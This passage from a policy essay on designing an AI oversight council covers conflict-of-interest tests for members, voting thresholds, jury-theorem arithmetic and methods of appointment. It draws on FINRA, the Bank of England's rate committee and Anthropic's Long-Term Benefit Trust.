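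A long list of machine-learning papers is not a reliable guide either. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating it as a qualification to judge catastrophic risks, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic AI safety concepts. Awareness has probably grown since then. In the same survey, familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted greater concern about AI's dangers. A panel that selected members for this knowledge would therefore probably also select for worry, whether studying the risks makes people worry or worried people are the ones who study them.

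Critics have made a related complaint about some of the small groups that test frontier models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that these groups have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members and donors see advanced AI as a grave danger. Sharing that view is not a financial conflict, and barring everyone who holds it would be as arbitrary as barring everyone who doesn't. A council can reduce the problem by choosing experts from several fields. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests people who have tested and evaluated defense technology, who are likely to have learned their habits outside the AI safety community.

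Selectors could also test the skill directly by giving each candidate an old report on a model's safety tests and asking what is missing from it. If the report were about the hacking-capable model, a good candidate would ask whether the company had chosen the testers.

### A conflict test in six steps

Evaluators, the outside groups that test AI models, have recently written conflict-of-interest rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 such groups, includes a question about whether staff on an evaluation also work for the company under test or its direct competitors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that this question misses people who have just left a company, have recently advised one, or are waiting for a job offer.

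A council needs a wider test. In the test below, "AI company" means any company the council oversees and any charity such a company controls. The time limits and percentages are judgment calls that a real council might make differently.

| Tie to an AI company | Disqualifies | Needs only disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment | A job or board seat now or in the past two years | Earlier jobs |
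| 2. Equity | Shares, options or promised shares, including those of a partner, parent, child or sibling | Broad index funds |
| 3. Grants and computing credits | More than 10% of the budget of the candidate's employer or research group | Smaller amounts; free access usable only for testing the company's models |
| 4. Consulting | Paid advice in the past two years | Unpaid or older advice |
| 5. Paid evaluation work | A current job at a group that the company pays for evaluations | A past job there, with no right to return |
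| 6. Later employment | Job talks under way, or refusal to stay out of AI companies for two years after leaving the council | Offers turned down before applying |

The two-year limits are cooling-off periods, which are compulsory waits between working for a company and overseeing it, in either order. FINRA's by-laws cover the previous year. The journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. A four-year wait would exclude many of the people who understand current frontier models, because knowledge of these models goes out of date quickly. One year may be too short for a former employee to stop thinking of the company's products as partly their own.

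The rule for equity should be stricter because the council's votes directly affect its value. Shares in a competitor matter too, since a member who owned part of OpenAI could gain from a vote to delay an Anthropic model. Bak-Coleman points to the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which count a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panelist with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. Disqualification is simpler for the example council, where a handful of companies all compete with each other and a member with shares in one company would have to sit out nearly every vote.

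Free computing is harder to classify. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier labs. But it uses significant amounts of free model access from the companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An expert who has never used such access may know little about the newest models. Access therefore seems acceptable if it is useful only for testing the donor's own products, but general computing credits are much like cash.

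Paid evaluation causes the most disagreement. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, turns down separate grants and investments from those companies, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out payment that depends on findings, and it also bars evaluators from being owned by a frontier company or having other significant business with one.

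These rules protect a single evaluation better than they protect the ongoing relationship between evaluator and company. An evaluator with a fixed fee still wants the next contract, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One contract that Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, also sees a potential conflict in these contracts. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites precedents from other industries in which auditors were compromised because the companies they audited selected, paid or employed them.

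Some of this risk is acceptable in an evaluator, because others can check its evidence. The standard should be higher for council members, because their votes may be hard to reverse.

A member's future employment can create a conflict of interest while the member is still in office. Bak-Coleman found that an evaluator involved in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The AEF-1 answer on simultaneous employment was still "No," accurately, because the question covers only current jobs. A council member should have to report such talks on the day they begin and stop voting until they end. The Council on Foreign Relations wants conflict rules that make evaluation a career in itself rather than preparation for a lab job. That will require someone to pay members during the two years when they can't work for the best-paying employers in their field.

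*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a useful last question from METR's own policy: if the organization published every detail of a conflict, would a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less? The question can catch ties that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship with a company's founder. But people tend to judge themselves generously, so someone other than the candidate should answer it.

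### Four candidates

A safety researcher works for a nonprofit that gets 30% of its income from testing one lab's models. She owns no shares, and her salary doesn't depend on her findings. She could satisfy Apollo's policy, but she fails the council's test at the fifth step because her employer needs the lab to renew its contract. She would qualify as an independent technical expert if she resigned with no right to return. If she stays, the council can still call her as a witness.

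A professor with a Turing Award last advised a lab four years ago and has sold the shares he received for that work. Another lab's computing credits cover a quarter of his research group's budget, and several of his students could not finish their doctorates without them. These credits disqualify him at the third step, but he could serve if a public grant replaced them.

An engineer who left a lab 30 months ago, sold all her shares and now tests software for power grids would pass the test if she agreed to stay out of AI companies for two years after her term. She would have qualified 18 months ago under FINRA's one-year rule, but would have to wait another 18 months under a four-year bar. She may still see the technology much as her former colleagues do, which the test cannot measure.

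The former hospital administrator now runs a patients' group. Last year an AI company's charity provided 4% of its budget. She discloses the grant and qualifies for a public-interest seat because she has a long record of working for people whom a cyberattack on hospitals would harm. She would not have qualified if the grant had reached 15% of the budget, even though she owns no shares in the company and earns nothing from it.

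### Whether strict tests leave enough people

The two candidates who fail are probably the two who know current frontier models best, which is the main objection to strict tests. The wider evidence gives this objection some support. The Council on Foreign Relations says that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the labs rely on a handful of small evaluators, most of them nonprofits. Bak-Coleman, writing about the AI Evaluator Forum's members, describes staff moving freely among AI companies, charities and evaluation groups.

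None of this establishes how many qualified people would pass the test. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a September letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. As a rough illustration, if the pool were 200 people and four in five failed, 40 would remain for the council's five expert seats. If 19 in 20 failed, ten would remain, and a few refusals would leave the council almost no choice. The real pool could be larger, since many qualified people did not sign, or smaller, since signing a letter takes no expertise. One of California's new laws creates a registry of evaluators, which may eventually allow a better count.

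The council can hear people with conflicts of interest as witnesses without giving them a vote, and it can widen the pool of candidates by recruiting from neighboring fields such as defense testing and software security. It can also help candidates end a tie, for instance by giving them time to sell shares or replace computing credits. If it still can't fill the seats, it should shorten the wait after past employment before it relaxes the rule on shares, because a former employee's loyalty may fade with time, while a shareholder has a financial interest until the shares are sold.

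Bak-Coleman, by contrast, would also examine the financial ties of an organization's funders. Some billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and he asks whether the public would accept the same arrangement between oil companies and the groups that inspect them. The comparison is fair, but disqualifying everyone with such an indirect tie could rule out much of the field. A council could apply the 10% limit to donors as well, making an organization's staff ineligible if a single donor with a large stake in an AI company provided more than a tenth of its budget. Smaller donations from such donors would go into a public register.

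### Composition drift

Members can also pass the test when they join and fail it later. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this "composition drift." Members who are supposed to represent the public accumulate conflicts of interest, and the board focuses less on public concerns, though every seat keeps its original label.

In *FINRA Governance Review* (2017), Stoltmann and Edwards raised significant concerns about five of FINRA's 13 public governors. One joined the board in 2013. The next year he became a director of an asset manager that owned a FINRA member firm, and in 2016 he bought 3,000 of its shares for about $102,000. By mid-2017 his stake was worth more than $500,000. Another governor started in an industry seat. FINRA's predecessor relabeled him "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, though he worked for the same insurance company throughout.

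Stoltmann and Edwards wrote for an association of lawyers who represent investors, and they wanted more investor advocates on the board. But they worked largely from public records, which anyone can check. It is less clear whether the governors broke any rule, because the by-laws never define a "material" business relationship. FINRA had stricter rules for arbitrators, who settle disputes between investors and brokers. Those rules would have barred the co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund, who could serve as a public governor, from being a public arbitrator.

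According to a 2012 report by Congress's audit office, which Stoltmann and Edwards cite, the SEC, which supervises FINRA, periodically checked whether FINRA's board had the required mix of members but had not examined conflicts of interest or recusals. Checking the mix confirms how members are classified, but not whether they still fit those classifications.

Three new conflicts of interest could give industry a majority on the example council. Suppose that a lab gives computing credits to one expert's university, another expert quietly begins job talks with a company, and a company's charity becomes the largest donor to a public-interest member's employer. The council would still formally have ten independent members and five from industry, but if those three voted with the industry members, they would form a majority of eight out of 15. The first and third conflicts could arise without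 the member doing anything.

An auditor should therefore put all ten independent members through the full test for new candidates each year and publish how many pass. Because members' own declarations are not enough, every AI company should also have to list its payments, grants, credits and job offers to council members and their employers. The auditor can then compare the company's list with the members' declarations and should immediately ask about any tie that a member left out. The auditor should also check for members who have moved from an industry seat to a public one without changing jobs, since their declarations will be consistent.

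## Setting the number of seats and the voting rules

Even if all ten independent members pass the conflict test every year, the industry may need only a few of their votes to win. That number depends on the number of seats, which members attend and how many votes a decision requires. The margin can be small, as it is on FINRA's board.

### How many votes the industry needs at FINRA

Thomas reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A majority of the 22 votes is 12, so industry governors who all vote together need two public governors to join them. If two public seats are vacant, a majority of the remaining 20 votes is 11, and the industry governors need only one public vote. If three are vacant, the 10 industry governors are a majority of the remaining 19.

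The real margin is smaller, because the chief executive also has a vote. Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, the chief executive is a governor but counts as neither public nor industry. In 2017 Stoltmann and Edwards counted 13 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. By September 2024, FINRA was reporting 12 public seats, and by August 2026 its board page listed 11. Thomas's figure may come from an early 2026 announcement in which FINRA described a 22-member board but listed seats that add up to 23.

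The industry kept its ten seats throughout. The by-laws let the board choose how many public seats it has, as long as they outnumber the industry's, so the minimum is eleven. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) therefore gives the board's possible size as 22 to 25.

In 2017 the public governors had 13 of 24 votes and could pass a measure on their own. Now they have 11 of 22, which is half, and need a vote from the chief executive or an industry governor. The industry governors still need two more votes, but one of those can be the chief executive's.

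Absences have the same effect as vacancies. A FINRA board meeting is valid if a majority of the board attends, including at least half the public governors, and most decisions need only a majority vote at the meeting. Governors cannot vote by proxy. Suppose all ten industry governors attend with the chief executive and six of the 11 public governors. The meeting is valid, and the industry governors have ten of the 17 votes, one more than they need to win.

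This is the worst case, because it assumes the industry governors agree. Small brokerages elect three of them and large ones elect another three, and small firms may be ruined by a rule that large firms can easily afford. A handful of AI companies might also disagree about a rule that favored one of them, but they would probably be more united against a rule that slowed them all.

### Majorities and vetoes on the example council

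The example council has a wider margin. A majority of its 15 votes is eight, so the five industry members need three independent votes. They need two if two independent members are absent, one if four are absent, and none if six are absent.

The council could avoid this problem by requiring eight votes to pass a motion, however many members attend. An absence would then count as a vote against the motion, so the effect of an absence would depend on how the motion is worded. An absence would help members who want a delay if the motion is to release the model, and members who want a release if the motion is to delay it.

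Even when independent members far outnumber industry members, the public-interest members lose by 10 votes to 5 if the experts side with the industry. A higher threshold for approving a release would protect them better. If approval takes 10 votes, any 6 members can block it. If it takes 11, any 5 can, so the public-interest members could impose the 60-day delay on the hacking-capable model by themselves.

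But an 11-vote threshold, though meant to protect hospital patients, gives the same veto to any other five members, including those from industry. The applicant's own representative is unlikely to vote to delay its model, but the other four industry members may work for its competitors. They would need only one more vote to block the model, and could do so to protect their own companies' sales.

A more precise rule would require eight votes for a release, including at least two from public-interest members. Four of the five public-interest members could then force a delay, without giving the industry a new veto. FINRA's attendance rule already counts public governors separately, though it doesn't require any of them to vote for a decision.

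Any veto also needs a limit, or a minority could renew the delay forever. The council could let four public-interest members impose one 60-day delay but require eight votes from any members to extend it. The first 60 days would give hospitals time to install updates.

### Why an independent majority is not a public-interest majority

FINRA's public governors illustrate the difference. The 11 on its board page include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and three former senior securities regulators. Only one, the lawyer for the Texas teachers' pension fund, has a listed job that clearly involves working for savers. The others may be excellent governors, and former regulators know where problems are likely to occur.

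On the example council, only five of the ten independent members are there to represent the public.

In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gregory Gondwe (2026), who studies journalism and platform governance at the University of Alabama, argues that a credible version of FARO, the regulator Google proposed, would need a public-interest majority. An independent majority, or a mix of independent and industry members, would not be enough. Gondwe accepts that regulators need technical expertise but thinks it should not determine policy alone, because workers, consumers, creators and local communities also live with the consequences.

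Gondwe's most distinctive point is about which harms a regulator examines. Google would have FARO handle dramatic dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave most others to existing law. That law works best when there is a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible institution, but some harms build up through many small decisions. For example, managers may use AI to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals without any single decision clearly breaking the law. A board of security specialists with no industry ties might never ask about such cases.

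Gondwe also worries that if FARO has to consider speed to market, a company's release schedule could come to count as part of the national interest, which would make every delay look unpatriotic.

Gondwe does not say how many seats the public should have. On a council of 15, a public-interest majority would take at least eight seats, leaving perhaps four for experts and three for industry. Those eight members could overrule every expert on questions of fact as well as value, which would make it even more important for the experts to publish their findings before the vote. The public-interest members would also disagree among themselves, since a patients' group and a small software firm may want different things from the same model.

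The argument is strongest for a council that writes rules or decides which harms to test for. A veto helps little there because it lets members block a proposal but not get one adopted. Five public-interest members who wanted tests on hospital software would still need three more votes. On a council that only releases or delays models, a veto gives the public much of the same protection and leaves the experts more influence over questions of fact.

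### What the jury theorem says about adding members

Designers often assume that adding non-experts makes a council's decisions less accurate. The size of the loss depends on whether members make the same mistakes. A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 helps explain why.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct, by majority vote. If each member has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

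If five experts are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%. The chance is 36% for exactly four and 17% for all five, so a majority is right 84% of the time. But if the five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single expert.

Replacing two of the five independent experts with members who are right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are also independent, lowers the majority's accuracy from 84% to 78%. The three remaining experts would also reach 78% by themselves, so the drop comes from losing two experts, and adding the two weaker members barely changes accuracy. A designer who wants public-interest members should therefore add seats for them, if possible, rather than take seats from the experts.

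If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, replacing some of them with less accurate members can improve the council's decisions. Suppose again that all five experts make the same mistakes, so their majority is right 70% of the time. Replacing three of them with members who are right only 60% of the time, but who err independently, raises this to 72%. This small gain would shrink if the new members relied on the same evidence as the experts, as public-interest members often must.

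Shared evidence is the most serious problem in applying the jury theorem to a council. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret ballots don't make errors independent, because people who never speak to each other can still be misled by the same report. It describes a more realistic version of the theorem in which larger groups are still more likely to be right, but only up to a limit that depends on how often the evidence points to the right answer.

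For example, suppose the company's test report is sound five times in six. When it is sound, each council member is right 80% of the time, and when it is misleading, only 20%. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of five is right 79% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if members erred independently, and a majority of 15 is right 83% of the time instead of 95%. Even a council of a thousand would be wrong about one time in six. A second set of tests, run by someone the company did not choose, could help more than adding any number of seats.

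The theorem also treats each member's accuracy as fixed, although discussion changes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually makes members more accurate by spreading what each one knows, but it can also spread a bad argument or give one confident person too much influence. In very large groups, discussion may work less well and members may put in less effort.

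The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. There is a correct answer to whether the model's refusals fail more than three times in 1,000, but philosophers disagree about whether questions of value have correct answers. Even if there is a correct amount of risk for hospitals to bear, nobody has measured how often experts or public-interest members identify it, so the 70% and 60% in these examples apply only to questions of fact.

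### What a higher threshold costs

The same arithmetic shows what a council gives up by making releases harder to approve. Suppose all 15 members are trying to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Each is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is safe enough, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed to release | Who can block | Safe models delayed | Dangerous models released |
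|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Any 8 members | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | Any 7 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 10 | Any 6 | 28% | 0.4% |
| 11 | Any 5 | 48% | 0.07% |
| 8, including 2 public-interest members | Any 8, or 4 public-interest members | 7% | 4.6% |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to 11 nearly eliminates dangerous releases, but it delays almost half of the safe models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a dangerous release is than a 60-day delay. The council might accept many needless delays when reviewing models that could shut down hospitals, but it should not when reviewing slightly better writing assistants. Real members would make some of the same mistakes as one another, so an 11-vote threshold would let through more dangerous models than the table shows.

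Requiring two public-interest votes changes the error rates very little, because the table assumes that all members are trying to answer the same factual question. The requirement matters when members agree on the facts but not on how much risk is acceptable. It would suit the example council better than an 11-vote threshold, because it gives public-interest members a veto on such questions without delaying half of the safe models.

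High thresholds can also change how people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror who reasons that a vote matters only if the other jurors are evenly split. The juror then gives the others' views more weight than the evidence alone would justify. Under an 11-vote rule, a doubtful member's vote decides the outcome only when exactly ten others favor release. The member might conclude that ten colleagues are unlikely to be wrong and go along with them. If several members reasoned this way, the higher threshold would protect the public less than it seems to. But voters may not think so strategically, and some care about voting honestly whatever the result.

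### Whether changing the members changes the decisions

The Bank of England's interest-rate committee is one of the best sources of evidence because it publishes how each member votes. Five of its nine members are internal members, who hold senior jobs at the Bank, and four are external members, whom the government appoints from outside.

Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, studied 142 meetings held between 1997 and 2009, when the committee had a total of 13 internal and 14 external members. At least one member dissented in 64% of the meetings. The researchers wanted to separate two reasons for disagreement. Members may assess the economy differently, or they may disagree about whether it is worse to set interest rates too low or too high. The researchers used surveys of outside economists and market prices to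 estimate what the committee believed before each vote, then fitted a model to the votes.

Internal members were more willing to vote for higher rates and judged the economy more accurately. The researchers used these estimates to simulate other committees when the economy was hardest to read. A single internal member chose the correct rate about 90% of the time. A committee of five did about nine percentage points better, but expanding it to nine added only one to three more points. A committee of nine external members was right 95% of the time. It took about 30 non-experts, such as politicians or members of the public with little background in the subject, to match five internal members.

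The figure for non-experts is easy to misuse because no non-experts sat on the committee, and the researchers assumed how inaccurate they would be. They also had to use the model to infer the correct interest rate, which nobody can observe. Hansen and colleagues warn that they cannot measure how one member's presence affects others through discussion, so their estimates would leave out the influence of an external member whose question changed three votes.

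Their finding that members still read the economy differently after long discussions supports giving members votes rather than only an advisory role. A single decision-maker who only listened to them might have lost some of what they knew.

Other studies of the same committee reach different conclusions about whether outsiders vote differently. Besley, Meads and Surico (2007), in *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, analyzed 971 votes by 19 members at 122 meetings. They estimated how strongly each member responded to the Bank's forecasts of inflation and output, and found no significant difference between internal and external members. Besley was an external member at the time. By contrast, *The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* finds that the two groups do respond differently to forecasts, and that insiders are more likely to vote as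 a bloc and to be on the winning side.

The studies also disagree about why outsiders might vote differently. *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* finds that external members have information that insiders lack, judging by how often the external members vote against the prevailing view among market economists. But it also finds that external members may exaggerate their expertise to get reappointed. *Delayed Doves*, an earlier paper by Hansen and McMahon, attributes the differences in voting to the two groups' positions in the institution and concludes that career concerns cannot explain them.

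These studies are more relevant to the example council's experts than to its public-interest members. The Bank's external members include many professional economists. The whole committee works toward an inflation target that somebody else sets, and it doesn't have to decide who should bear a risk.

Consumer representatives on the committees that advise US drug regulators are a closer match for public-interest members of technology councils, since they sit beside scientists and speak for patients and other users of medicines. Comparing their votes with the scientists' would show how often the two groups disagreed, but not whether a representative had changed a scientist's mind or affected the regulator's decision.

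A broader study, *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020), examines whether advisory committees across the US government are fairly balanced in their points of view, as federal law requires. Feinstein and Hemel drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served between fiscal years 1997 and 2017. They could estimate the politics of 1,081 of them from campaign donations.

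The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republicans. A new adviser's expected score was 0.61 points further right under President George W. Bush than under President Obama, on a scale where most scores fall between −2 and 2. That is about the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. A general promise of balance evidently did not stop presidents from choosing people who agreed with them. A rule that reserves a fixed number of seats for each defined kind of member is easier to enforce, though a president could still fill those seats with allies.

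Feinstein and Hemel measured who served on the committees and when agencies used them, but not how members voted. More than half of the people in their sample had no donation score and may have been less partisan. They also examined four committees that political appointees had used to counter their own agencies' career staff. The appointees succeeded in two cases, including one about childhood lead poisoning under Bush. In a third, about family detention centers under Obama, career staff blocked the committee's proposed reforms. The fourth was still unresolved. Changing the advisers can therefore help change policy, but four cases are too few to show how often it does.

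None of these studies tests a council that can delay a product and gives public-interest members votes. However, the Bank of England simulations suggest that a small group of accurate experts gains little from adding more such experts. A sixth expert on the example council would therefore probably add less than a public-interest member who knew how hospitals install updates.

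## Choosing who appoints the members

When a council reserves five seats for public-interest members, someone must still choose who fills them. Many people could meet the definition, and an appointer who wants five agreeable members can probably find them. The same is true of experts. The council's designers can choose among five main appointment methods, each of which gives more influence to a different person or group.

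| Who chooses | Who gains influence | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | The party in power | Officials choose allies, or leave seats empty |
| The regulated companies | Companies that vote together | Members protect the companies that can re-elect them |
| Outside constituencies, such as patients' groups | People who are already organized | Whoever writes the list of groups controls the outcome |
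| The sitting members | The founding members and whoever chose them | Members pick people like themselves |
| A lottery | Whoever briefs the members afterward | Few people accept, and those who do depend on the briefing |

### Elected officials

Elected officials answer to voters, so they have a good claim to choose the people who will decide how much risk the public bears. But voters rarely punish a president over an appointment to a technical council, so presidents are fairly free to choose friends.

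The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which only gives advice, shows how far that freedom goes. President Trump named his first 13 members in March 2026, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Nearly all the others also ran, founded or invested in technology companies. The main exception was the physicist John Martinis, who also has a quantum computing company. On the example council, Zuckerberg and Brin could hold only industry seats.

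The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents and the functions it performs. It also calls for safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by the appointing official. But the Act doesn't list the points of view or give any of them a share of the seats. Officials can also easily defend a one-sided technology council by citing its functions, since it plainly needs people who build the technology.

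Judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the balance rule. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington enforced it against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. A court can easily recognize when a group has been left out entirely, but would struggle much more to decide how many patient advocates are needed to balance a dozen executives.

The Act also exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. This exemption may apply to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its four named leaders all hold government posts, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's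 chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The announcement, reproduced in the conservative outlet RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), promises engagement with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. None of these groups has a representative among the four leaders.

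The force is not an oversight council, and groups that coordinate agencies are normally made up entirely of officials. But Ferguson's place on the force illustrates a danger that conflict-of-interest rules miss. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), the FTC was already investigating several of the companies that signed the White House accord. Austin suspects that the administration could hold antitrust enforcement in reserve to stop the labs from agreeing to slow down. A council member with that kind of outside power could push the council toward the president's view even with no ties to industry.

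If the president, the leaders of both parties in Congress and a group of state governors each filled some seats, no single election could change the whole council. Each might still choose allies, but those allies would disagree with one another.

### The companies under oversight

Companies are well placed to choose industry members because they know who understands their business. Thomas wants them to elect those members jointly, partly because a board with one seat per company, plus enough independent governors to outnumber the company members, would be too large. He accepts that the founding developers may insist on a seat each at first. In that case, the law should require elections once membership passes a set number.

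The voting method then determines which companies are represented. Suppose six companies elect the example council's five industry members, and each company casts a vote for every seat. Any four companies that agree can fill all five seats. If each company instead has a single vote, the two companies outside that bloc can guarantee themselves a seat by backing the same candidate. A small developer could gain more from that change than from most conflict-of-interest rules.

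Companies should not choose the public's representatives. Under the Federal Reserve Act, member banks elect each regional Reserve Bank's Class B directors, who are meant to represent the public. A director who wants a second term therefore has a reason to please the banks.

Google used the simplest form of company appointment in March 2019, when it named eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. One of them, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

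Both sides of that dispute had a case, because conservatives and the people whom employees thought James would harm are both large parts of the public that AI affects. Google had chosen every member itself, without publishing a rule about whom they were to represent, so it had to defend each choice as its own preference. A rule would not have ended the disagreement, but people might have argued about which groups to include before anyone was appointed, when changes would have been easier to make.

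### Outside constituencies

Outside groups can nominate members directly. An association of small hospitals, for example, could nominate the former hospital administrator. She would then report back to the association, whose members could tell her when she had misjudged what hospitals need. A member appointed by a president or a company would have no such group to report to.

When groups nominate the members, whoever writes the list of groups gains power over appointments. The White House's list for the Super Intelligence Force names religious organizations but not labor unions, although many workers expect AI to affect their jobs. Any list also favors people who have already organized. Hospitals have associations and staff who can fill in nomination forms, but scattered people harmed by a flawed model may not know about one another.

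Politicians can also join a council through the seats that groups fill. Churches, unions, employers and many other organizations send members to the council that oversees ZDF, a German public broadcaster, and so do governments and parties. In 2014 Germany's Constitutional Court found that too many members were close to the state and limited such members to a third of the seats. A council on AI would need a similar limit on members close to companies, because companies can fund a patients' group as easily as they can fund a university. The example council's conflict test covers a group that gets more than 10% of its budget from one AI company, but not a group that gets 8% from each of several. When a group nominates a member, the 10% limit should therefore apply to its combined funding from AI companies.

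### The sitting members

A council that chooses its own members does not depend on politicians or interest groups. Many hospitals and charities select their boards this way. The best-known example in AI is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees only one company and chooses directors instead of judging models. It has chosen its own members for long enough for some of the method's effects to be visible.

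Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who serve one-year terms and elect later trustees. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The three lawyers, who helped design the Trust for Anthropic, say the short terms are meant to make trustees reevaluate one another often. Anthropic says trustees own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time and service.

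Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust and is the only founding trustee still on it. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair who joined in July 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs's appointment left one seat vacant.

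The former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, created the vacancy when he resigned in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The example council's rule against joining an AI company within two years of leaving would have prevented the move. Without such a rule, even trustees who own no shares can see the company as a possible employer.

Stubbs's appointment raises a milder concern. When trustees and the company look for candidates together, they are more likely to think of people who already know the company well than of people who avoid its products. As Harvard's adviser on generative AI, Stubbs had helped secure faculty access to Anthropic's Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). A university's purchase of software would not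 disqualify him under the example council's test, and there is no sign that it led to his appointment.

The kind of member has changed too. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, but none of the current four made a career in AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may want this, since much of their work is choosing directors. Still, nobody outside can require them to appoint a safety researcher or someone who speaks for the public to the vacant seat.

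The Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a reprint of an NPR report. It fills only three of those seats on its own. The Trust nominates the fourth director, but a nominating committee that the founders will probably control must consent, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders effectively choose the other three directors, so the Trust's majority depends on someone the founders can probably refuse.

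Nasdaq requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is such a company because of the Trust's power over its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, so one of the leaders the Trust was meant to check could help choose the directors who oversee them.

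The founders and shareholders can also abolish the Trust, with the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders' votes. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could combine to neutralize the Trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing. Such a step would be embarrassing and might never happen, but trustees who know it is possible may pick directors the founders would accept.

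### Thomas's dual-approval rule

Thomas's plan for an AI self-regulatory organization also has the sitting governors choose new ones, but industry and independent governors vote separately. The plan would fill each independent seat in four steps.

1. A nominating committee, most of whose members are independent, proposes a candidate to the full board.
2. The industry governors vote, and a majority of them must approve.
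3. The sitting independent governors vote, and a majority of them must approve as well.
4. The supervisor may veto the winner. If it does nothing, the candidate takes the seat.

The last step protects the board from a hostile administration. Under an ordinary confirmation rule, the administration could keep seats empty by never acting, but with a veto, it has to reject someone openly. Thomas doesn't limit the number of vetoes, however, so an administration willing to take the criticism could keep rejecting candidates until it got one it liked. Requiring written reasons, which a court could review, would make repeated rejections harder.

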